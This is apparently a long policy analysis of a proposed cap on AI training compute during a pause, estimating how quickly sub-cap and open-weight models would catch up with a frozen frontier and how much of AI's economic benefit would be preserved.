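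These trials probably understate what AI could contribute during a pause that started now. They tested AI models working alone, and people working with AI might do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that public models have become much better at AI research since the trials.

Small models are also relatively easy for AI researchers to work on, because experiments are fast and cheap. One NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so an AI model can test hundreds of ideas. But a full run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, so AI models would have to choose which ideas to test at that scale. The NanoGPT trials provide little evidence of how well they would choose.

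Companies could assign more copies of existing models to research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. During a pause, chips that had been training frontier models could run more copies. But if each copy found the same easy improvements, as the NanoGPT results suggest, the extra copies would add little.

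A cap would also interrupt the feedback loop in which better models help build better ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would accelerate on its own if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent gain was about 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers probably overstated how much AI helped them. Under a low cap, new models would at first be worse at AI research than the frozen ones, so even a 15% gain per point would not set off this acceleration. The loop could restart only when a permitted model surpassed the best frozen model at AI research.

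## Would models trained under the cap catch up with the frozen frontier?

Models trained under the cap would probably catch up, but it could take anywhere from a year to several decades. If a pause froze the frontier at 10²⁷ FLOP and training methods kept improving by 3x to 10x a year, models trained under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would catch up in three to six years, and models trained under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in one or two. If progress slowed sharply during the pause, models under the lower cap could stay behind for decades. Today's open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, but the leading open-weight models probably exceed MIRI's cap, and their developers have been learning from a frontier that is still advancing.

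### A simple estimate

A model trained under the cap catches up when its effective compute equals the training compute of the best frozen models. If efficiency improves by the same factor g each year, a run at the cap has an effective compute of cap × gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the frontier's compute and solving for t gives:

*years to catch up = ln(frontier compute / cap) / ln(g)*

At 3x a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 9 × 10²⁴ after two and 7 × 10²⁶ after six. It would pass the frontier, set at 10²⁷ FLOP, during the seventh year. The table gives the years needed to reach the same frontier for other caps and rates.

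| Cap (FLOP) | 1.6x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 19.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The columns span the published estimates, and 3x to 10x a year is the most defensible range for recent years. The rate of improvement can matter more than the cap. Models capped at 10²³ FLOP would catch up sooner at 10x a year than models capped at 10²⁶ FLOP would at 1.6x a year.

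The formula assumes that two models with the same effective compute are equally capable, and that developers under the cap start with methods as good as those behind the frozen models. If their methods started half as efficient and efficiency grew 3x a year, catching up would take nearly eight months longer.

It also assumes that the frozen models do not improve, but MIRI's draft would allow some further post-training of existing models. If this raised the best frozen model by five ECI points, catching up would take about 14 months longer at 3x a year.

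### How far ahead is the frontier?

Few people outside the leading companies know how much compute their best models took to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

But the largest run does not always produce the best model. GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on the ECI, though it was trained with only about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year from there, it reaches about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable round number between the two projections. If the true figure were five times higher or lower, the time to catch up would change by about a year and a half at 3x a year, or about eight months at 10x.

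Benchmark scores suggest that small models would catch up sooner than the simple estimate implies. In May 2026 the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 14 ECI points ahead of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the best model likely to fit under MIRI's cap. Tenfold more compute adds about 9 points, so the gap equals about 36 times as much training compute, compared with 1,000 times in the simple estimate. Developers would close it in 3.3 years if training became 3x as efficient each year, and in 1.6 years at 10x. Kimi K2.5, which fits under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, was 11 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap that would take 2.6 years to close at 3x and 1.2 years at 10x.

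The difference could have several causes. GPT-5.5 Pro may have taken less than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and distillation may have given the smaller models a head start that their compute totals leave out. Small models also tend to do better on public benchmarks than in real use, which would make the shorter estimates too optimistic. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B is 141 to 151, which by itself allows a gap of 8 to 18 points.

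### If progress slows

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the yearly gain stays constant. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for research progress gives a very different answer if compute for experiments stops growing when the pause begins. The table shows how many years it would take to reach 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, starting from an improvement of 3x a year. The higher β is, the faster new improvements become harder to find.

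| Cap (FLOP) | Constant 3x a year | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 16 | 90 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 56 | over 900 |

If efficiency multiplies by the same factor each year, every tenfold improvement takes the same time. If β is 1, efficiency instead rises by the same absolute amount each year, so going from 100x to 1,000x takes ten times as long as going from 10x to 100x. A low cap would then hold models back for much longer than the simple formula suggests.

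These times are considerably shorter for the smaller gap in benchmark scores. Closing that 36x gap would take about 9 years if β were 0.5 and about 32 years if it were 1.

The slow columns are more realistic for a limit on each company's total compute than for a cap on individual runs, because a cap on runs would still let companies run more small experiments.

### Why a lead in compute loses value

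A developer can close much of the gap in performance long before matching the leader's compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose spending on each training run grows about 3.6x a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every run. The leader also starts at $1,000, which initially buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. For both developers, methods improve 2.8x a year and hardware improves 1.4x a year, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9x a year and the leader's grows about 14x.

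The researchers convert effective compute, C, into prediction error, L, with a Chinchilla scaling law:

*L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

No amount of compute removes the last 1.7, so only the first term separates the two developers. Their formula gives these values for that avoidable error:

| Years | Meek developer | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
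| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because its effective compute grows faster. But it soon has little avoidable error left, while the meek developer still has plenty, so the meek developer's error starts to fall by more each year than the leader's. The gap in error is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. Under an older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

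The researchers also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. About 13 tokens are enough when the gap is 0.2, but the observer needs about 265 when the gap has fallen to 0.01.

A lead on a benchmark also shrinks eventually, because scores level off near the top. The lead lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

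Data from real models support only part of this theory. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly approaching the best models on MMLU-Pro. But a model that is cheap to run may have taken a lot of compute to train.

The researchers lacked the compute estimates they needed to study training directly, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. The gap between models of a fixed size and the best models appeared to be constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, it was widest in 2023–2024, although the theory predicted a peak around 2027. The researchers call these data inconclusive. Parameter counts were available only for open models and are a poor guide to training compute, because developers now train small models heavily.

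The theory also assumes that every model learns to predict the same kind of text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model skills beyond imitating human writing, and the researchers are unsure whether their conclusions apply to models trained in these ways. They also expect a small advantage to matter more in competition, where one model can look for situations that its opponent handles badly.

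### Accuracy and task length

Whether the gap shrinks also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper limit, under fairly mild conditions, the gap disappears only if scores grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, raises log log C only from 4.01 to 4.13.

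Their main example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Since no agent can be right more than 100% of the time, this engineer will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project at an acceptable risk of failure. Projects have no maximum length, so this engineer keeps benefiting from larger models.

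The same improvement in a model can look very different to the two engineers. Suppose each step of a task fails independently with probability ε. The longest task that the model completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. If a cheap model fails on 4% of steps and an expensive one on 1%, these task lengths are about 17 and 69 steps. If the failure rates later fall to 1% and 0.1%, the lengths rise to about 69 and 693 steps. The gap in accuracy per step has then shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.9, while the gap in task length has grown from 52 steps to 624.

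Progress also has no upper limit when errors are counted in orders of magnitude. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability cuts errors tenfold, as does going from 99.9% to 99.99%. These steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, and each takes the same multiple of compute. A developer whose compute grows faster will therefore keep increasing its lead. Even halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla scaling law.

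Chess engines can keep getting stronger against one another, but an engine running on a budget smartphone can already beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat human players therefore has no use for a stronger one.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's time horizon. They start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The developer with a fixed budget then follows the same path as the leader at about 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give:

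| Years since GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The researchers describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts. By the tenth year, the two models are almost equally good at one-hour tasks, but the leading model can take on projects about 200 times as long.

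### What changes when the leader stops

Both papers assume that the leader's compute keeps growing, which makes catching up harder than it would be during a pause. If the frontier is frozen, permitted models can catch up even on measures without an upper limit. They match the frontier on any ability that depends only on effective compute once their effective compute reaches the frozen level, and then surpass it. This is true whether the ability is measured by accuracy or by task length.

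Gundlach and colleagues tested a case in which the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, and found little effect on the gap in prediction error. But the leader in that case still benefited from better methods and cheaper hardware, whereas during a pause the leader's existing models would not change.

Because of diminishing returns, models trained under the cap would catch up more slowly over time. According to one scaling law, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has an avoidable error of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods improved 2.8x a year, developers would close half of this gap in the first 2.5 years and all of it in 6.7 years.

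A FLOP cap keeps the meek developer from using one of its advantages, cheaper chips. As chip prices fall, $1,000 buys more FLOP, but a developer already at the cap isn't allowed to use the extra FLOP in a single run. If the pause capped spending per run instead of FLOP, hardware gains of 1.4x a year would shorten the 6.7 years to about five.

The choice of measure still affects how much users gain before permitted models catch up. Suppose the best frozen model has a time horizon of ten hours. A permitted model starts with a thousandth of its training compute and improves 10x a year. Applying the relationships in Fogelson and colleagues' projection gives:

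| Years into the pause | Permitted model's time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 minutes | 29% |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 51% |
| 2 | 3.3 hours | 73% |
| 3 | 10 hours | 88% |

After two years, the permitted model has closed about three-quarters of the gap in success on one-hour tasks, but less than a third of the gap in task length. An engineer who checks the work every hour might already switch to it if it were cheaper, but one with a ten-hour project would have good reason to stay with the frozen model for another year.

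Some rewards depend only on which model is best. If a government awards a contract to the developer of the most capable model, for example, the developer of a permitted model slightly worse than the frozen one gets nothing. Training under the cap would therefore bring none of these rewards until the permitted models caught up.

Both papers also assume that better methods spread to every developer. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies keep some methods secret, which could slow other developers down. This secrecy might matter less during a pause, because the leading companies could use those methods in the models they train under the cap.

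### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer the best record of how quickly other developers have caught up with the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that these models had trailed the frontier since January 2023 by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months) and 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In that analysis, an open model counted as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. By this standard, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. At times the gap has closed completely. Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

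The average lag between January and May 2026 was slightly longer, at four months and 8 ECI points. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would raise the average to six months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, closer to the stricter estimate.

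Even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Companies with closed models also do not always release their most capable ones.

Government tests show similar or longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

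The gap varied greatly between tests. On GPQA Diamond, where the best models are close to a perfect score, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on short tasks and just under seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

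The longer lag on the network attacks fits the idea that larger models keep more of their advantage on long tasks. But AISI ran fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence. It also found that the overall lag in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

Later results do not show the lag narrowing further. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. A month earlier, it had found a lag of about seven months on a visual test of assembling IKEA furniture.

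Lyptus Research measured cyber ability by time horizon and found that open models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. The frontier's time horizon has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models can complete tasks about half as long. If the lag and the doubling time stay constant, the gap in task length will grow from an hour and a half when the best closed model can complete three-hour tasks to six hours when it can complete twelve-hour tasks.

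| Source | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall (ECI) | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall (ECI) | 4, or 6 by the stricter method |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 |

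### Why these lags do not apply under a low cap

By Epoch AI's estimates, leading open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro exceed MIRI's cap but would fit under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which closed the gap in 2024, would exceed both.

Models that fit under 10²⁴ FLOP have usually been further behind, though the three examples here are too few to establish a trend. Gemma 2 9B scored 120 on the ECI in June 2024, still below the 126 that GPT-4 had scored 15 months earlier. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 145 in February 2026, about eleven months after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that level. Phi-4 did better, scoring 131 in December 2024, six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.

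A lag behind a moving frontier also differs from the time needed to catch up with a frozen one. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders partly by using more compute and learning from each new closed model. If only the closed companies stopped, open-weight developers might catch up within about half a year.

Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, open-weight developers would have little room to increase their training compute and no new frontier models to learn from. They would have to close the 8-point gap mainly through better methods. This would take about eleven months if those methods made training 10x more efficient each year, and nearly two years if they made it 3x more efficient.

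Models trained under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to catch up with their developers' earlier models. Moonshot's training run for Kimi K2.5 used almost six times the cap, so the company could not legally repeat it. Matching Kimi K2.5 within the cap would take about nine months if training efficiency improved 10x a year, or 19 months at 3x.

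## How much of AI's economic benefit would sub-cap training preserve?

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate. Indirect evidence suggests that in the first years of a pause, existing models would preserve far more of AI's economic benefit than sub-cap training would add. Sub-cap training would mainly make existing abilities cheaper and produce specialised models, which would be a poor substitute for the better frontier models that buyers pay a lot for. Charlie_Guthmann asked in September 2026 how much a pause would lower economic growth over one year, five years or longer, and the question is still open.

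### What buyers pay for

Many software companies buy AI through marketplaces that offer models from many developers. The marketplaces record how many tokens customers use and what they pay.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, one of the largest AI model marketplaces. Closed models processed 80% of its tokens on average, although they cost about six times as much as open ones, and took more than 95% of the revenue. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026) reports that the open share of tokens had grown to about 30% by late 2025. Role-play accounted for about half of that open-model use, and programming for 15–20%.

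Open-weight models have since gained much more in token volume than in revenue. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) covers a competing marketplace up to July, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the August figures. In October, heise online (2026) reported that open models' share of tokens had passed 70%.

| Period | Marketplace | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
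|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenRouter | 20% | under 5% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| October 2026 | Vercel | over 70% | – |

Larger businesses are also using more open-weight models. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that these models' share of tokens among customers of Databricks, a data software company, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

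All of these models would stay in use during a pause, so their shares do not measure what sub-cap training would preserve. Whether a model is open-weight also doesn't show whether a cap would permit training it, since the leading open-weight models probably exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and some cheap closed models might fit under it.

The data are more useful as evidence of what buyers want from a new model. Vercel concludes that customers decide how capable a model they need, then look for a low price among the models that qualify. In July, DeepSeek's cheapest model processed nearly a fifth of all tokens at a sixteenth of the average price. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens, at more than four times the average price of other companies' tokens. A low cap would let developers keep improving models for the cheap work, but most of the money goes to harder work.

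Part of the premium may have little to do with ability. Nagle and Yue found that many users chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. They suggest that trust, habit and the cost of switching could explain this. Benchmarks may also fail to measure what customers need. Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects in June that many businesses wanted to switch to open models but found them too weak on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

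Nagle and Yue estimate that moving these users to the better open models would have saved them $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of all spending on such services. Users could save that money during a pause without anyone training a new model, so the saving counts towards the value of existing models. The researchers also estimate that users already gained only $350 million to $1.23 billion from choosing open models over closed ones, at most 3.5% of the researchers' lowest estimate of the market.

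That small figure leaves out two of the main ways sub-cap training adds value, because the study excludes fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines. Fine-tuned models are heavily used. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customised. By comparison, all of OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in a week in November, or 30 trillion a day (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Lambert warns that all measurements of open-model use are very imprecise.

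Some uses hardly appear in spending data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Those models already exist, so sub-cap training would add models for other languages and crops.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

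The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. No new levels would appear at the frontier during a pause, so within about two years, prices for even the best models' abilities would be falling at the slower rate.

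Part of the decline in prices would stop without new training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year because of competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They looked at open models separately to remove the effect of competition, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Algorithms accounted for about 3x a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which leaves 1.7x to 3.3x for everything else.

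| Source of lower prices | With existing models only | With sub-cap training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and better serving software | Continues | Continues |
| Competition between sellers | Continues until profit margins are thin | Continues, with more models to choose from |
| Smaller models matching older, larger ones | Stops | Continues for abilities that fit under the cap |
| Small models learning from ever better teachers | Stops | Stops |

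Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives distillation as its main example of a smaller model matching a larger one. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open models depend on distillation as heavily as some closed companies claim, they are largely relying on research that those companies paid for. Past price trends therefore probably overstate what developers could achieve with a fixed set of teacher models.

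Suppose a task costs $1 on a frozen frontier model when the pause begins. Competition and cheaper chips halve the price each year, and better small models from sub-cap training cut it by a further factor of three each year. After two years, the task would cost 25 cents without sub-cap training and about 3 cents with it. Someone who does the task once would save 75 cents because of competition and cheaper chips, and only another 22 cents because of sub-cap training.

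But people use AI more when it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If demand is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price and e the elasticity, the benefit to buyers of a price cut is:

*benefit = ∫ p^(−e) dp, from the new price to the old price*

The table gives the benefit for every task that buyers would have paid for at $1.

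| Elasticity | Chips and competition ($1 to 25 cents) | Sub-cap training (25 cents to about 3 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.75 | $0.22 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| 1.2 | $1.60 | $3.64 |

At an elasticity of 1.2, sub-cap training adds more than twice as much as chips and competition, because the very low price makes a great many minor tasks worth doing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between January and November 2026 while the average price fell 83%. By its measure, elasticity fell from 5.5 in the spring to 1.2 by the autumn. Even 1.2 may be too high, since some of the growth probably came from better models and new customers rather than lower prices.

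This calculation applies only to tasks that a permitted model can do. For a task that still needs the frozen frontier model, sub-cap training saves nothing until a permitted model can do it too.

Benchmark prices may also fall faster than the cost of finished work. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira points out that a business also pays for retries, checks and a person to approve the result. Those costs would limit the savings from a cheaper model. Another reader, Nils Lehr, argues that investors have been subsidising prices, which would have fallen more slowly if AI companies had charged enough to cover their costs. Investors might be less willing to provide that subsidy during a pause.

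### The value of better models

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of the economic benefit that could be lost in a pause. It tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, using 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and count a project as automated if the agent's version is at least as good.

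The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November.

| If the frontier had frozen in | Best agent's score | Projects out of 240 | Share of what the best agent could do in November 2026 |
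|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 6% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 38% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 100% |

The benefit preserved therefore depends heavily on when the pause starts. A pause that began in October 2025 would have forgone about 93 of the 99 projects within 13 months, while one that began in December 2026 would keep all 99. Better scaffolding would have recovered some of the 93, since the July tests also used stronger scaffolding than earlier ones.

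Sub-cap training would have recovered very little of this. Grok 4, one of the leading models of mid-2025, scored 2.1%, or about five projects. The best model likely to fit under MIRI's cap in early 2026 was about as capable overall as those leading models, so it would probably have done no better. CAISI judged the best open-weight model of June 2026 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which scored 2.5%. Even a cap high enough to allow that open-weight model would have left developers far behind Fable 5 on this kind of work.

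Even with a later start, the remaining loss would not be small. Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*, 2026). Future models could also do work that nobody currently hires freelancers for.

The index measures ability, which is worth less if customers can't rely on it. A customer who gives all 240 projects to Fable 5.2 gets about 99 acceptable results, but somebody has to check all 240 to find them. Raising the share of acceptable results from 41% to 90% would add more value than the extra projects alone, because many customers could then do much less checking.

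### Slow adoption and spare chips

People who expect a pause to do little economic harm often argue that businesses have not yet made full use of existing models. A hospital still introducing its first AI system, for example, might benefit more from training its staff than from a better model.

A pause would also free chips to serve more users. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and shift much of it away from making models more capable. They give an example of a company before and after the change:

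| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this illustrative example, the company could serve about 2.7 times as many tokens with the same models and chips. Under a full pause, it could serve 4.9 times as many if it used everything except the idle 7% to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's strictest option would broadly require this, which would leave no compute for sub-cap training. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

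The extra capacity would be a one-off gain. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, as companies installed more chips and ones better suited to the work. At that rate, a 2.7-fold increase equals about eight months of ordinary growth. Growth might slow during a pause if investors had less reason to pay for new data centres.

Companies would also have to find buyers for the extra tokens. If the price elasticity were 1.2, they would have to cut prices by about 56% to sell 2.7 times as many tokens, and revenue would rise by only 18%. If it were 5.5, as in the second quarter, a cut of about 17% would be enough. Users would benefit in both cases, though at the lower elasticity many of the extra tasks would be worth little to them.

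The main objection to the slow-adoption argument is that better models bring in new uses. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's marketplace went to models added in the previous six months. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that by November a model's half-life in use was only six weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model built for long agent tasks, use of the company's models more than quadrupled within the month, while its older models lost only a little traffic. Most of K3's use therefore added to use of the older models rather than replacing it.

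Vercel's customers switch models unusually quickly because they only need to change one line of code, while a hospital may also need regulatory approval and new procedures. Some of Vercel's customers also switch to get lower prices, which sub-cap training could continue to provide.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 suggests that many customers can do without a particular frontier model. Export controls removed Fable 5 from Vercel's marketplace for three weeks in June. Use returned to its previous level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Many earlier customers had apparently found alternatives, though these probably included other frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

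Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect a short pause to reduce economic benefits only slightly in medicine and other fields where change takes years. It is a weaker reason to expect this in software development, or during a pause long enough that businesses run out of new uses for the frozen models.

### An illustrative split of the benefits

How much of AI's economic benefit a pause preserves depends on how much of that benefit would have come from future models. The example below uses assumed values to show how the main uncertainties affect the result. It covers the fifth year of a pause and sets the benefit AI would have provided that year without a pause at 100.

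In the base case, models that already existed when the pause began would have provided 50 of the 100, including gains from their wider adoption. Models trained later would have provided the other 50. Of that, 10 would have come from cheaper and specialised small models, which developers could still train under either cap, and 40 from models better than those that already existed.

Sub-cap training recovers some of the 40 once permitted models pass the frozen frontier. Without a pause, the frontier would have gained 14 ECI points a year, or 70 over five years. If training methods improve 3x a year, permitted models gain about 4.3 points a year, or 21.5 over the same period. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they start 9 points behind a frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP and are 12.5 points ahead after five years. If each point is worth the same, they recover 12.5/70 ≈ 18% of the 40, or about 7. Under a cap of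 10²⁴ FLOP, they start 27 points behind and are still behind after five years, so they recover none of the 40.

| Assumptions | Frozen models | Added under 10²⁴ | Forgone under 10²⁴ | Added under 10²⁶ | Forgone under 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 33 |
| Frozen models provide 80 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Frozen models provide 20 | 20 | 16 | 64 | 27 | 53 |
| Methods improve 1.6x a year | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
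| Methods improve 10x a year | 50 | 20 | 30 | 31 | 19 |
| Cheaper and specialised models provide half of the later gains | 50 | 25 | 25 | 29 | 21 |

The total loss depends most on the share of the benefit that frozen models would provide. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% quadruples the loss under either cap. The Remote Labor Index is evidence for a low share, since the best agent of October 2025 could do only 6% of what the best agent could do 13 months later. But businesses could spend much of the five years putting existing models to work, so slow adoption is a reason to expect a high share.

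Raising the cap a hundredfold preserves only another 7 points of the benefit in the base case. It preserves nothing more if methods improve 1.6x a year, and another 11 points if they improve 10x a year. Whether a higher cap is worth having therefore depends largely on the pace of algorithmic progress. That pace matters less under the low cap, where most or all of what sub-cap training adds comes from cheaper and specialised models.

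This analysis may underestimate the value of training under the low cap. If permitted models started only 14 points behind, as benchmark scores suggest, they would add 14 in the base case instead of 10. On the other hand, some specialised models, such as Cursor's coding model, took more compute to train than MIRI's draft would allow.

If methods improved 3x a year, sub-cap training would recover none of the benefits of better models in the first two years of a pause, even under the higher cap.

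## Would the cap have to fall as small models improve?

The cap would have to fall if training methods kept improving and governments wanted to stop permitted models from becoming more capable. If methods improved 3x a year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² over four years, and many scientific models would then need exemptions. Governments could keep the cap steady by restricting research into better methods, but small general-purpose models would then hardly improve. Governments could also reasonably leave the cap alone for the first few years, because models trained under it would start well behind existing ones.

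### How better methods weaken a cap

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that a compute cap works only if training a dangerous model takes a large cluster that inspectors can monitor, and if any model trained below the cap is safe.

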